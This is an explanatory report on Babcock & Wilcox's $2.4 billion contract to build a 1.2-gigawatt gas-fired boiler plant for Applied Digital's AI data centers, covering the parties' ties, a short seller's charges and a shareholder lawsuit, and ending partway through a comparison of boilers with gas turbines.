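# The $2.4 billion Babcock &amp; Wilcox contract to build gas-fired power for Applied Digital's AI data centers

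## The contract and the companies behind it

On 4 March 2026 Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), a boiler maker in Akron, Ohio, announced a $2.4 billion contract to build a gas-fired power plant for AI data centers. The plant will have four natural gas-fired boilers with steam turbine generators, each set producing 300 megawatts, for a total of 1.2 gigawatts. The contract is a design-build agreement, under which one firm engineers a facility, buys its equipment and builds it. The customer is Base Electron, a new power producer founded by the team at Applied Digital, a data center developer in Dallas, to supply the developer's campuses. These terms are from B&W's press release (Babcock & Wilcox, 2026). On an earnings call that August, B&W said the project was in North Dakota (Babcock & Wilcox, 2026).

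A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both units measure how much power a plant can produce, or a customer can draw, at a given moment. Averaged over a year, an American home draws a little more than one kilowatt, so a steady 1.2 gigawatts would supply about a million homes. Some data centers use as much electricity as an entire city, according to Reuters' *$2.4 Billion Gas-Fired Power Project Approved to Supply AI Data Centers*. Power Magazine's *Babcock & Wilcox Will Deliver 1.2 GW of Gas-Fired Capacity* reports that Applied Digital designed the first phase of Delta Forge 1, a campus it is building in the southern United States, for 430 megawatts of utility power. That is enough to run up to 300 megawatts of computing equipment, plus cooling and other overhead. At full output, the Base Electron plant could supply nearly three campuses of that size.

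B&W's design burns natural gas in a boiler to make steam, which turns a turbine. Coal plants have worked this way for more than a century. Gas-fired plants usually use a gas turbine instead, a relative of the jet engine. In a simple-cycle plant, the gas turbine drives a generator and vents its hot exhaust. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust heat also makes steam for a second turbine, so the same fuel yields more electricity. B&W pitches its older design as faster to deliver than either.

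### Who builds, who owns and who buys

B&W builds the plant, Base Electron will own it, and Applied Digital is to buy power from Base Electron under separate supply agreements. Base Electron is an independent power producer, a company that owns power plants and sells their output but is not a utility. It is responsible for paying B&W, which earns its money from construction rather than from electricity sales.

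B&W has been in the boiler business for nearly 160 years. When it first announced the project, Babcock & Wilcox (2025) reported an installed base of more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity worldwide. Much of its ordinary income comes from parts and services for existing plants. B&W is easy to confuse with BWX Technologies (BWXT), a separate listed company, because the two businesses once belonged to the same company and BWXT's website still carries old Babcock & Wilcox press releases. 24/7 Wall St.'s *BWX Technologies beats earnings for a sixth straight quarter* (2026) mentions BWXT's nuclear components and naval propulsion work.

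The contract price is about fifteen times B&W's revenue for the last quarter of 2025, which Reuters reported as $161.0 million. The contract followed a period of financial trouble. In the spring of 2025 there was substantial doubt about whether B&W could stay in business, according to Babcock & Wilcox's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. Management sold or closed seven businesses over 2024 and 2025, mainly to reduce debt, and concluded that the steps it took in 2025 had removed the doubt.

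Applied Digital, which dates from 2021, designs, builds and operates data centers for AI, networking and blockchain work. It calls its AI campuses "AI factories". Its Polaris Forge 1 and 2 projects are in North Dakota, as is the planned power plant. In March 2026, Power Magazine described the pair as a $3 billion, 700-megawatt complex due online later that year, with the cloud computing company CoreWeave leasing the first campus. The company's Delta Forge 1 is due to begin operating in mid-2027.

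B&W has described Base Electron in more than one way. (The company is unrelated to Basin Electric, a North Dakota power cooperative.) In the March press release, B&W called it "an independent company from Applied Digital" but said the two had an exclusive customer-provider relationship. Babcock & Wilcox's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission the same day, listed the counterparty as "Base Electron, Inc., an Applied Digital Company". By May, B&W was calling it "an IPP backed by Applied Digital" (IPP stands for independent power producer). Applied Digital owns about 10% of Base Electron. The press release mentioned "its investors" without identifying who held the rest.

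B&W's documents are also vague about where the electricity goes. In its press release, B&W described Base Electron's business as supplying both the grid and contracted customers, and in its filing it described the plant as a way to "offset" all the power in use at an Applied Digital data center. "Offset" fits a front-of-the-meter plant, which sells its power through the public grid and has no direct wire to a single customer. The data center would draw its power from the grid while the plant fed a matching amount in.

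Siemens Energy will design and supply the steam turbine generator sets. It is a subcontractor to B&W and has no ownership stake in the plant or role in selling its output.

The remaining party did not sign the construction contract at all. BRC Group Holdings (BRC), formerly B. Riley Financial, is a financial company that owned about 20% of B&W's common stock at the end of March 2026, and the shareholders now suing B&W describe it as the largest holder. B&W's first-quarter report shows how many other roles BRC has had:

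- It may nominate one member of B&W's board, under an agreement from 2019.
- It is one of the agents through which B&W sells new shares to the market, for 3.0% of the gross proceeds of the sales it handles.
- It became B&W's adviser on debt financing in early 2026, for 3.0% of the value of any qualifying deal.
- It stood behind B&W's bank credit line from January 2024, originally for about $3 million a year. The bank released it from that promise on 25 February 2026, the day before B&W signed with Base Electron.

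B&W discloses its relationship with BRC, listing it as a related party in its accounts. It is not rare for a small listed company short of cash to have a large shareholder that also sells it financial services. BRC matters to the Base Electron contract because the critics say it also had ties to the customer.

### From limited notice to full notice

B&W first announced the project on 4 November 2025, before the company that later ordered it existed. Its counterparty then was Applied Digital itself. The two had agreed a limited notice to proceed, which allows early work to start before the parties settle the full contract. B&W valued the job at over $1.5 billion and described it as one gigawatt, although the plan already had four 300-megawatt units, which total 1.2 gigawatts. B&W expected full release of the contract in the first quarter of 2026, and this happened on time. It also expected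 the plant to begin operation in 2028, but in its quarterly report of August 2026, Babcock & Wilcox (2026) gave 2030.

Applied Digital also took a financial interest in its supplier. Under a letter agreement of 4 November, which the companies corrected in December, it paid $2 million for 500,000 B&W shares and received a warrant to buy 2.6 million more (Babcock & Wilcox, *Amendment to Letter Agreement*, 2026). A further warrant, for up to 7.86 million shares, would vest if the project reached a definitive contract. These "customer warrants", which B&W granted in connection with a customer contract, have an exercise price of $4.11 a share. Applied Digital therefore stood to gain if B&W's stock rose, and the order it was sponsoring was likely to raise the price.

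Base Electron was incorporated on 23 December 2025, seven weeks after the limited notice. About nine weeks later, on 26 February 2026, it entered into the design-build agreement with a B&W subsidiary, replacing the limited notice. In its filing, B&W put the price at "up to" $2.4 billion, made up of a fixed fee and much larger variable charges. In a guarantee dated the same day as the agreement, Applied Digital promised B&W that it would perform Base Electron's obligations if Base Electron did not. B&W left the guarantee out of the summary of the agreement that it filed with the regulator in March.

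B&W announced the agreement on 4 March with its fourth-quarter results and said it had received full notice to proceed, which is the customer's authorization of work on the whole contract. Its shares rose nearly 23% before the market opened. On 18 March, Applied Digital transferred half of the warrants, covering 5.23 million shares, to Base Electron. The warrants gave the right to buy B&W stock at $4.11 and were worth a good deal then, since the stock had closed at $13.29 on 5 March. By early November it had closed at $3.25, according to *Babcock (NYSE:BW) Shares Up 10.1%* (Garza, 2026), and at that price the warrants offered no immediate profit.

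A job that B&W finished long ago shows the difference between the two notices more clearly. In April 2011, B&W and its partner KBR won a $668 million contract for a 95-megawatt waste-to-energy plant in West Palm Beach, Florida. B&W spent the following months on engineering and design under a limited notice. The full notice then added $178 million to its backlog for the rest of its design and construction work, according to Babcock & Wilcox's *BW Receives Full Notice to Proceed on Waste to Energy Plant Project* (2012). Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet recorded as revenue. Investors use it as a guide to future sales, so a full notice can move a share price long before construction begins. At the end of June 2026, B&W's backlog was $2.6 billion, most of it from the Base Electron contract.

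B&W said in the headline of its March announcement that Base Electron was also "evaluating" an option for a second 1.2-gigawatt plant. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said in the same press release that his company was evaluating the option with Base Electron to support future development. B&W gave no price, site or deadline for the option, and the $2.4 billion does not include it.

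It is probably not the "second data center project" that Kenneth Young, B&W's chief executive, mentioned on the August earnings call. Young expected that project to get its full notice before the end of 2026, and B&W had reserved manufacturing slots at Siemens Energy in anticipation of it. Those slots are for twenty 50-megawatt turbines, a different design from Base Electron's four large units, and Young was describing talks with several data center customers.

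### What is in dispute

B&W and Applied Digital present the plant as a fast way to get power that is otherwise scarce. Wolfpack, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), and the shareholders suing B&W doubt that the plant is needed and that the customer can pay for it. They also question whether BRC was on both sides of the deal. Rosen Law Firm's *BW DEADLINE* (2026), published to recruit clients for the case, describes the proposed class as people who bought B&W securities between 5 November 2025, the day after the limited notice became public, and 11 March 2026, a week after the full notice.

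Apart from BRC's position, the disagreement is about whether a boiler plant can enter service sooner than gas turbines, and at what fuel cost. It is also about whether Applied Digital's campuses need 1.2 gigawatts that they could not get from the grid, where Base Electron's money will come from, who takes the loss if the project stops, and how much B&W has built and collected so far.

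## The companies' case for the deal

The companies argue for ordering power early because data centers take less time to build than power plants. A developer that signs a tenant before arranging new generation will keep the tenant waiting. Applied Digital broke ground on Delta Forge 1 in the winter of 2025–26 and expects the campus to begin operating in mid-2027, about a year and a half later. The first schedule for the Base Electron plant, which B&W pitched as fast, ran from November 2025 to some time in 2028.

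### Demand for power, and the wait for it

US power demand reached record highs in 2025, Reuters reported, and forecasters expected it to grow faster in 2026 as technology companies built more data centers. Wes Cummins of Applied Digital measures the demand by the spending of "hyperscalers", the largest cloud computing companies, which he wants as tenants. On an earnings call on 8 April, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Applied Digital Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), he said the biggest American ones were reportedly spending nearly $700 billion a year on capital projects, up from the about $400 billion he had cited three months earlier. He acknowledged that some people had questioned the slow pace of new leases across the industry, but said several hyperscalers were interested in every site he was marketing.

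By the next earnings call, on 27 July, Applied Digital had signed leases for three more campuses with a single hyperscaler, according to AllMind's *Q4 2026 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call* (2026). That brought the total to five campuses, with 1.41 gigawatts of computing load and $36 billion of contracted lease value. The company was marketing another 1.7 gigawatts, and Cummins said rents had risen over the previous six months.

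The leases are good evidence that tenants exist, but the companies offered less evidence of how long a buyer must wait for power. In its March results, Babcock & Wilcox (2026) cited "lengthy delays in obtaining combustion turbines" (another name for gas turbines) but did not say how long they were. Cummins pointed to Elon Musk's view that all the spare power on the grid would not be enough for future data centers. President Trump made a similar argument in his State of the Union address in February. EnergyTech's *Babcock & Wilcox Leads $2.4 Billion Power Plant Project* (2026) reported that he called the grid old and said he was telling technology companies to build their own plants.

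Applied Digital planned to build at three sites in North Dakota through 2028, and Cummins expected them to use up a significant amount of the state's spare power. Base Electron was to start bringing its units online in late 2028, about when he thought the available grid power would run out. B&W has since moved the plant's start to 2030, which would leave a gap if his grid forecast is right.

### Why Applied Digital backed a separate producer

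Applied Digital picks its sites first for power, then for fiber connections, labor and local politics. In the March announcement, Cummins called the Base Electron plant "a critical step in turning power into operational AI capacity", according to Babcock & Wilcox. In July he called power "the single most valuable and constrained resource in our industry". He said the plant should allow existing campuses to expand and new ones to open, and he thought this was worth more to shareholders than Applied Digital's 10% stake in Base Electron.

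Rough arithmetic supports him. The Delta Forge 1 lease is worth about $7.5 billion over its base term, for 300 megawatts of computing that needs 430 megawatts from the utility. At that ratio, the plant's 1.2 gigawatts would run about 840 megawatts of computing. The same rent would bring in about $21 billion over the base term, compared with $2.4 billion to build the plant. This comparison favors the plant, because the rent also has to pay for the data centers and the $2.4 billion excludes fuel. Still, a developer short of power could justify considerable risk to get more. Cummins eventually wants 5 or 6 gigawatts of computing load across his campuses.

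Tenants' preferences are part of the reason for another company to own the power plant. A developer that cannot get enough grid power can put generators beside the data center, an arrangement known as "behind the meter". But Cummins said in April that the hyperscalers he hoped to work with preferred grid power "by far". A front-of-the-meter plant, which supplies the grid, suits them, and Base Electron would choose where to connect it so that the power reaches Applied Digital's sites.

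In March Cummins spoke of "dedicated" generation, and EnergyTech reported that the plant would supply the campuses directly. In April he changed emphasis, saying that Base Electron was not building on-site generation for Applied Digital and that the plant should benefit everyone on the grid. He argued that it would help contain consumers' bills and reduce the capital that utilities need to raise. As evidence that data centers can help other customers, he said the company's campus at Ellendale, North Dakota, had saved ratepayers about $31 million. But he attributed that saving to the campus's use of existing infrastructure. A new plant has its own construction costs to recover, so the Ellendale saving is weak evidence of how it would affect bills.

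Applied Digital would also have struggled to pay for the plant itself. It ended February with $2.7 billion in debt and $2.1 billion in cash, less than the plant's price, and it was in the middle of building several campuses. Its usual way of raising money would not have helped much, because a power plant selling into the grid has no lease with a hyperscaler behind it. When a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating leases a campus, the investment firm Macquarie puts up three-quarters of the equity, and Applied Digital borrows on the strength of the tenant's credit.

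Base Electron can look for a different kind of investor, one who wants what the March announcement called "stabilized power infrastructure returns". A company normally includes another company's assets and debts in its own accounts only if it controls that company. Applied Digital's stake of about 10% would ordinarily fall well short of control, so the cost of the plant should stay off its books. Cummins did not mention accounting in his prepared remarks in April. He described Applied Digital's backing as "limited credit support", a guarantee given in exchange for its stake that would end once Base Electron raised at least $50 million or went public. If Base Electron finds enough investors and the arrangement works as planned, they will pay for the plant, and Applied Digital will get the use of the power and a share of Base Electron's profits.

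### What the order did for B&W

B&W sold several businesses in 2025 to cut its debt, including Diamond Power International for $177 million before costs and Allen-Sherman-Hoff for $29 million, according to Babcock & Wilcox (2025). Its net debt (debt minus cash) fell from $337 million at the end of 2024 to $119.7 million a year later. B&W also raised $65 million by selling new shares in the same week that it announced the limited notice.

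What B&W lacked was growth. Its revenue was $581.0 million in 2024 and $587.7 million in 2025.

B&W reported a 2025 backlog of $2.8 billion, 470% higher than at the end of 2024. This included the Base Electron order, although B&W did not sign the contract until 26 February 2026. The order makes up about 86% of the backlog and accounts for the whole increase. Without it, the backlog would have been roughly $0.4 billion, while the 470% figure implies about $0.5 billion at the end of 2024. The backlog slightly understates the rest of the business, because most orders for parts and services are filled too quickly to enter it. Revenue from those orders grew 17% in 2025.

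Management expected the project to start adding to profit almost at once. In November B&W had set a 2026 target, excluding data centers, of $70 million to $85 million for adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. In March it raised the target to between $80 million and $100 million, partly because of Base Electron. Adjusted EBITDA for 2025 was $43.7 million. Kenneth Young had told analysts in November that B&W might book 10% to 15% of the project's value in 2026 and most of it in 2027 and 2028, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

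Young also argued that the job was safer than B&W's past large projects because the company had built these boilers before and was not introducing new technology. Most of the contract is cost-plus, meaning the customer pays B&W's costs plus a margin.

B&W's main selling point is speed. In March Young said the company could deploy its plants "faster than traditional combined-cycle or simple-cycle gas technologies". He had explained in November that B&W already owned the construction drawings for its 300-megawatt boilers, so it could start manufacturing with little new engineering. B&W also expected to find factories with room for its orders, he said, because many more companies make steam turbines than make the large gas turbines that other plants need. Cummins said at the time that the design was about as efficient as the simple-cycle turbines Applied Digital had evaluated, and quicker to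 deploy.

On B&W's 16 March call, Young said that reusing old designs could shorten a standard delivery schedule by up to a year, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Babcock & Wilcox Enterprises Inc Earnings Call* (2026). He was comparing the project with a typical new boiler project, which starts with months of design work. He did not say how much sooner B&W would finish than a gas turbine project would.

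### The projects that might follow

Much of the Base Electron order's appeal to B&W was that it might lead to others. In November the company said the deal had added more than $3 billion to its "pipeline" of possible contracts it had not yet signed, bringing the total above $10 billion. By March the total was above $12 billion, even after B&W had moved the Base Electron order from the pipeline to its backlog.

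Jeff Grampp, an analyst at Northland, asked on the March call whether the contract had persuaded other buyers that boilers were a real answer to the power shortage. Young said it had brought "very significant" interest from hyperscalers, utilities, developers and other power producers around the world, though only some of them had real projects. Most of the data center projects under discussion needed 1 to 2 gigawatts, although B&W might supply only the boilers and turbines for some and leave construction to another firm.

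B&W's pipeline is an uncertain estimate, and its definition seems to have loosened. In November the company defined it as potential revenue with "a reasonable likelihood of contract execution". In March it defined it as opportunities under active discussion that "could reach a decision to proceed over the next 36 months". A project can meet the second definition without being likely to happen, so the rise from $10 billion to $12 billion may partly reflect the change in wording. In March Young hoped to announce something on the next project within several weeks, but in August he was still waiting for its full notice to proceed.

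### The share price on 4 March

B&W's stock was already up 28% for the year before the announcement, AP's *Babcock & Wilcox* (2026) reported. It closed at $8.10 on 3 March. The next morning it rose nearly 23% in premarket trading, when relatively few shares change hands. It then opened at $9.73, up 20%, according to MarketBeat's *Babcock (NYSE:BW) Shares Gap Up*. Paul (2026), in *Why Did BW Stock Jump 33% Today?*, put the day's gain at 33%, but the stock closed at $11.80, up 45.68%, according to Webull's *A Look At Babcock & Wilcox Enterprises (BW) Valuation*, an article by the research site Simply Wall St.

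Investors had known about the project for four months when B&W's stock jumped sharply, but the order was now firm and much larger than B&W had first indicated, and there was talk of a second plant. B&W also published its fourth-quarter results the same morning, with revenue above analysts' forecasts, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

Professional opinion of B&W had improved before then. Craig-Hallum upgraded the stock to "buy" the day after the limited notice became public, with a target price of $7. Northland began covering it in January with a target of $10. D.A. Davidson raised its target from $1.50 to $6 but stayed neutral. Situational Awareness, an AI-focused investment fund, bought about $8.6 million of the shares in the last quarter of 2025. By the close on 4 March, the stock had passed all three targets. Anyone who bought at $11.80 was counting on a higher price than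 these analysts had forecast, although the analysts had set their targets before the full notice.

Optimists argue, according to Simply Wall St, that B&W has paid down debt and so will pay less interest, leaving it better able to profit as its pipeline turns into contracts. The stock also looked cheap relative to sales, trading at 1.8 times annual revenue compared with 4.7 times for similar companies. Yet the accompanying valuation was only $8.33 a share, and a second estimate, based on future cash flow, was $4.32. In another article on Webull, Simply Wall St noted that moving so much of the AI pipeline into the backlog increased both the potential gains and the harm that delays or cost problems could do.

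Small investors were less restrained. Paul quoted a user of Stocktwits, a social network for traders, who expected a profit margin of at least 20% over the next two years in the worst case. A 20% margin on the $2.4 billion contract would be $480 million, about eleven times B&W's adjusted EBITDA for 2025.

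## The case against the deal

B&W's stock kept rising for about a week after the announcement. It reached $14.93, a seven-year high, according to Yahoo Finance's *Babcock & Wilcox (BW) Hits 7-Year High on 70% Price Target Upgrade*. On 12 March 2026, the firm Wolfpack Research published a report attacking the contract, and the shares fell 11.59% that day to close at $13.05.

Wolfpack, a short seller, had bet against B&W's stock, according to Newsquawk's *Wolfpack short Babcock & Wilcox Enterprises (BW)*, so it stood to gain if its report led other investors to sell. That is a reason to check its claims, many of which can be checked against public records.

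### Wolfpack's charges

Wolfpack's main charge was that B&W's largest shareholder had an undisclosed connection to B&W's customer. It reported that Bryant Riley, chairman and co-chief executive of BRC, was a director of Base Electron, that Base Electron's registered address was BRC's headquarters, and that Base Electron did not exist when B&W announced the limited notice. The shareholders suing B&W recount these findings in their *Class Action Complaint* and rely on Wolfpack for most of their allegations about Base Electron.

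Wolfpack suggested that the real aim of the contract "may be to provide exit liquidity" for BRC, meaning eager buyers who would let BRC sell its B&W shares at a good price. On this theory, the contract was a way to push up B&W's stock. As evidence, Wolfpack cited a $10.4 million sale of B&W shares that BRC had reported in February. It also argued that Applied Digital's campuses did not need the plant, and that Applied Digital could end its guarantee for as little as $50 million. According to *Babcock & Wilcox (BW)*, a notice to investors from the law firm Lowey Dannenberg, Wolfpack also alleged that the deal might never materialize.

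Riley's directorship, the address and the date of incorporation are the kind of facts found in a company's registration papers. Wolfpack inferred its claim about the deal's purpose from them and hedged it with the word "may".

The day before Wolfpack raised the subject, Hudson Labs, which sells software for analyzing company filings, had warned its clients about B&W. *Red Flags at Babcock & Wilcox ($BW)*, by its head of analytics, Somani, described links between BRC and the chief executives of both companies. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, was also president of B. Riley Asset Management, a BRC subsidiary that had rented space from Applied Digital. B&W had hired its chief executive, Kenneth Young, through a consulting agreement with another BRC affiliate. BRC stopped being a related party of Applied Digital in April 2025, seven months before the limited notice, so its link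 to that company may have weakened by the time of the deal.

Somani also concluded that B&W and Applied Digital were not dealing at arm's length, as independent parties acting in their own interests, because Applied Digital bought $2 million of B&W stock in November 2025. This is weaker evidence than the people with ties to both companies. Applied Digital paid $4.00 a share, slightly more than the market price, and got about 0.4% of B&W. The warrants that came with the purchase mattered more, but B&W granted them openly as part of the deal.

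In its March filing, Babcock & Wilcox pointed investors toward Applied Digital as the company behind its customer. According to the plaintiffs, none of B&W's announcements that day mentioned any connection between BRC or Riley and Base Electron.

In its August quarterly report, B&W still covered BRC under related-party transactions and discussed Base Electron elsewhere, as a customer. B&W evidently does not consider Base Electron a related party, and it may be right. The accounting rules depend largely on control or significant influence, and one director does not necessarily have either. That conclusion could change if BRC or Riley also owns a large part of Base Electron, and B&W's documents account only for Applied Digital's share.

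In April, Cummins described the arrangement as credit support in return for a stake. That would explain Applied Digital's part in Base Electron, but not Riley's.

### What BRC sold and what it kept

The sale that Wolfpack cited was at $9 a share. InsiderBid's *BRC Group Holdings, Inc*, a listing of trades by company insiders, records it as a sale of about 1.2 million shares on 11 February 2026, or 100% of the holding. Yet BRC still owned about 19% of B&W at the end of June.

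BRC reported selling all the shares it held directly, in its own name, but it held most of its stake indirectly, through subsidiaries or other entities. In America, anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed company must report each trade on a Form 4, which lists direct and indirect holdings separately. The figure B&W gives for BRC's "beneficial" ownership includes both.

The February form was a joint filing by BRC, two related companies (BRF Investments and B. Riley Securities) and Riley himself. The plaintiffs attribute the sale to BRC. Some press accounts omit the distinction between direct and indirect holdings. Home News Now's *B. Riley's latest 10-Q shows recovery* (2026), for example, said that the data center deal lifted B&W's stock just before BRC "sold off" its shares.

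BRC's percentage stake in B&W has fallen a long way, mainly because B&W has more shares outstanding. Somani put the stake at 30.3% in B&W's annual report of March 2025. The number of shares outstanding rose from about 95 million at the end of 2024 to 149 million by June 2026, which would have cut the percentage of a holder who neither bought nor sold by about a third. BRC's holding fell from just under 30 million shares to about 28 million. The February sale was about 4% of its stake.

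The timing of BRC's sale does not fit Wolfpack's theory well either. BRC sold two weeks before B&W signed the contract with Base Electron and three weeks before the stock jumped 45%. If it had waited until 11 March, the day before Wolfpack's report, the same shares would have brought in about $6.7 million more. There is also no sign that it sold during the spring, when the price was even higher. B&W issued more than 12 million new shares between March and June, enough to reduce a 20% holding to about 18%, but BRC still held about 19%. InsiderBid's latest entries for BRC are purchases of 130,000 shares at $4.98 on 11 November.

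The sale did benefit from the rally after the limited notice, since $9 was 140% above the price on 4 November 2025. But $10.4 million is a small sum for a plan that supposedly required a $2.4 billion contract, and BRC remained exposed to the later fall in B&W's stock.

### Other ways to gain

BRC could profit without selling. Between 4 November and 11 March, the rise in B&W's stock added roughly $300 million to the value of BRC's stake. Riley owned 20% of BRC in March, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Bryant R. Riley*, so he indirectly held about 4% of B&W. A stronger B&W also had less need for BRC's guarantee of its bank credit line, which ended in February.

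BRC also earned fees. On 4 November 2025, the day it announced the limited notice, B&W signed an agreement with BRC and another firm, Lake Street, to sell up to $200 million of new stock. The offering raised $67.5 million in two days, about $50 million of it from one institution. B&W said on the Friday that it would pause the sales and on the Monday that it would resume them. At the agreed commission of 3%, the two firms would have earned about $2 million from the first two days, split according to which firm handled each sale.

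In the first half of 2026, B&W paid BRC another $1.3 million in commissions and $5.0 million for financial advice. The advisory fee equals 3% of B&W's $150 million credit facility plus a flat $0.5 million, and B&W is spreading the cost over the life of that facility. BRC therefore seems to have earned the fee on the same refinancing that released it from its guarantee. In May, BRC led the underwriters that sold 12.4 million new B&W shares, and the group took $11.8 million. Home News Now noted that BRC had also published research supporting the stock while holding a large stake in it.

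B&W discloses all of this in its filings and lists BRC's "significant influence" among its risks. The filings show that BRC gained from B&W's success in several ways, but not that it arranged the Base Electron order to bring about that success.

B&W itself was the largest seller of its stock, raising about $325 million after fees from the November offering, further sales in early 2026 and the May offering. At the end of 2025, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $131.5 million; by June, its assets exceeded its liabilities by $57.4 million. B&W was open about the connection with the project, saying in November that the share sale "closely follows" the limited notice. Companies often issue stock after good news, but doing so is improper if the news is misleading, as shareholders suing B&W allege it was.

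### The lawsuit in Ohio

An investor named Cho filed the case on 14 April 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Ohio, according to InvestmentNews' *Investors sue Babcock & Wilcox over allegedly inflated $2.4B AI deal* (2026). Cho is suing B&W, Young and the chief financial officer, Cameron Frymyer, but not BRC, Riley or Applied Digital. In the proposed class action, Cho seeks to represent everyone who bought B&W securities between 5 November 2025 and 11 March 2026, except the defendants and people connected with them.

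The plaintiffs say B&W hid that BRC was on both sides of the contract and that Applied Digital did not need the plant. They argue that investors who knew this would have doubted that B&W would ever collect the revenue it advertised. They are suing under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against securities fraud, and Section 20(a), which extends liability to people who control a company.

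To win under Section 10(b), plaintiffs have to prove several things:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something important to a reasonable investor.
- It did so knowingly or recklessly.
- Investors relied on the statement when they traded.
- They lost money because of the deception.

On the first point, the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company's failure to disclose a fact breaks the rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. B&W's description of Base Electron helps the plaintiffs here. B&W chose to describe its customer's founding and backing to investors, so the plaintiffs can argue that the description was misleading because it was incomplete.

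That argument is much weaker for the start of the class period. B&W could not have disclosed in November that Riley sat on Base Electron's board, because Base Electron was not incorporated until 23 December. The plaintiffs would need evidence that BRC was already involved when Applied Digital was the counterparty.

The plaintiffs complain that B&W did not tell investors how cheaply Applied Digital could end the guarantee, but they take the terms from Applied Digital's own public filing. To show reliance, they invoke a legal presumption that the price of a widely traded stock reflects public information. If so, B&W's stock price should have reflected Applied Digital's filing too. B&W can make a similar argument about Base Electron's registration papers, although investors are much less likely to look for those.

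The plaintiffs base their claim of intent on the $67.5 million that B&W raised in November and on the executives' knowledge of the guarantee's terms. But the money went to the company, and courts generally look for a more personal motive than a wish to raise capital.

B&W's August report discloses a possible motive that the plaintiffs did not plead. In 2022 B&W had promised some managers shares that would vest only if the stock closed at $12 or more. It closed at $13.29 on 5 March, the day after the contract announcement, and half a million shares vested, worth about $6.6 million. The report does not identify the managers. In the second quarter B&W also bought back stock from some directors for $5.0 million, or about $21 a share. *Insider Buying* (Lincoln, 2026) reported that one director, Philip Moeller, bought 3,000 shares at $4.65 in November. The payments show that people inside B&W gained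 personally from the high share price, which is common when a company pays its managers in stock, but they are not evidence that anyone knew of a deception.

### The share price and the investors' losses

The plaintiffs give $3.74 as the closing price on both 4 and 5 November 2025, even though they say the stock rose $1.06, or 22.1%, on the 5th. The stock most likely closed at $3.74 on the 4th and $4.80 on the 5th, a gain of about 28%. The $1.06 rise is 22.1% of $4.80, so someone probably divided by the later price and then copied the wrong close. The warrants' exercise price of $4.11 supports this reading because it is almost exactly 10% above $3.74.

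The prices below through 12 March come from the *Class Action Complaint*, though two of them are calculated from the daily changes it gives. The May price is calculated from the proceeds Babcock & Wilcox reported for its offering. The August price is from FinancialContent's *Babcock & Wilcox Enterprises, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:BW) Stock Quote*, and the November 2026 price is from Garza.

| Date | Price of a B&W share | Event |
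|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | $3.74 | Last close before news of the limited notice |
| 3 February 2026 | $11.15 | Winter rally |
| 11 February 2026 | $9.00 | BRC's reported sale |
| 3 March 2026 | $8.10 | Last close before the full contract |
| 4 March 2026 | $11.80 | B&W announces the full contract |
| 11 March 2026 | $14.76 | Last day of the class period |
| 12 March 2026 | $13.05 | Wolfpack publishes its report |
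| Mid-May 2026 | about $18.50 | B&W's public offering |
| 4 August 2026 | $10.24 | Midday trading |
| 6 November 2026 | $3.25 | Close |

Wolfpack's report cost shareholders $1.71 a share on the day it came out, but the stock was still above its 4 March close. Two months later, with all of Wolfpack's charges public, investors paid about $18.50 a share. They may have judged the charges wrong, or less important than the demand for power.

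The recovery in the stock price could sharply reduce what the plaintiffs can claim. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, an investor's damages generally cannot exceed the price paid minus the stock's average price over the 90 days after the truth emerges. If the 90 days start on 12 March, they include the May offering. An investor who bought at $14 and held the shares throughout that period could claim no damages under this formula if the average was above $14.

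The plaintiffs tie their losses to 12 March, and their complaint does not cover the stock's fall from $18.50 to $3.25 later in the year. That fall does not prove that Wolfpack was right about BRC, because the price also depends on B&W's results, its other projects and the market's enthusiasm for AI.

The case is at an early stage. The court gave investors until 15 June 2026 to apply to be lead plaintiff, according to SueWallSt (2026), a law firm's service for finding clients. Home News Now reported in August that B&W faced more than one legal action. No ruling on the allegations had been reported by early December, and they remain unproven. Normally the lead plaintiff files a revised complaint and the defendants ask the judge to dismiss it. The 1995 law generally bars plaintiffs from demanding internal documents until the judge has decided that request, so any records about BRC's role in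 Base Electron may stay private for some time.

### Why a conflict would not make the plant a sham

If Riley sat on Base Electron's board, B&W's investors had good reason to want to know. Which investors this might have hurt depends on who owns Base Electron. If BRC owns a fifth of B&W and little or none of Base Electron, it would want Base Electron to pay B&W a generous price, at the expense of Base Electron's other investors. If BRC owns most of Base Electron, it would gain from a low price, which would hurt B&W's other shareholders. Both cases involve a real conflict of interest over the price of a real plant.

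Wolfpack's theory also requires that the people behind the order cared about B&W's share price and had little interest in the electricity. The ties are consistent with that, but they also fit an ordinary business explanation. Applied Digital wanted other investors to pay for a power plant. BRC is in the business of raising money, knew the chief executives of both companies, and had a large investment in B&W, which needed orders. It would have been a natural choice to help set up the new power producer, and a company with no offices of its own might well use its backer's address. Developers routinely create a new company to own a single power plant, often after preliminary work has begun, so the date of Base Electron's incorporation is not suspicious in itself.

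The ordinary explanation is also an inference. It would be easier to accept if B&W had described BRC's role in March, when doing so would have done the company little harm. But how well a deal is disclosed doesn't determine whether the plant gets funded and built. Base Electron's ability to pay and the equipment B&W orders for the site are better evidence of whether the plant is real than the names on Base Electron's board.

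## Steam boilers compared with gas turbines

B&W and Applied Digital were roughly right that their boiler design is as efficient as a simple-cycle plant. But a plant that runs day and night normally competes with combined-cycle plants, which use about 30% less fuel. The companies' claim that boilers can start sooner than gas turbines now looks weak. B&W was aiming for 2028, but Base Electron now says the plant could start in the second half of 2030, according to Minot Daily News' *Energy company to fuel data center* (2026). Several gas turbine plants should be running by then.

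### How each plant makes electricity

In a boiler plant, fans blow air into a furnace, where burners mix it with natural gas and burn the mixture. Steel tubes full of water line the furnace walls, and the water boils at high pressure. The hot gases then pass over more tubes, which heat the steam far above its boiling point, typically to about 540°C. The steam expands through rows of turbine blades and turns a shaft that drives a generator.

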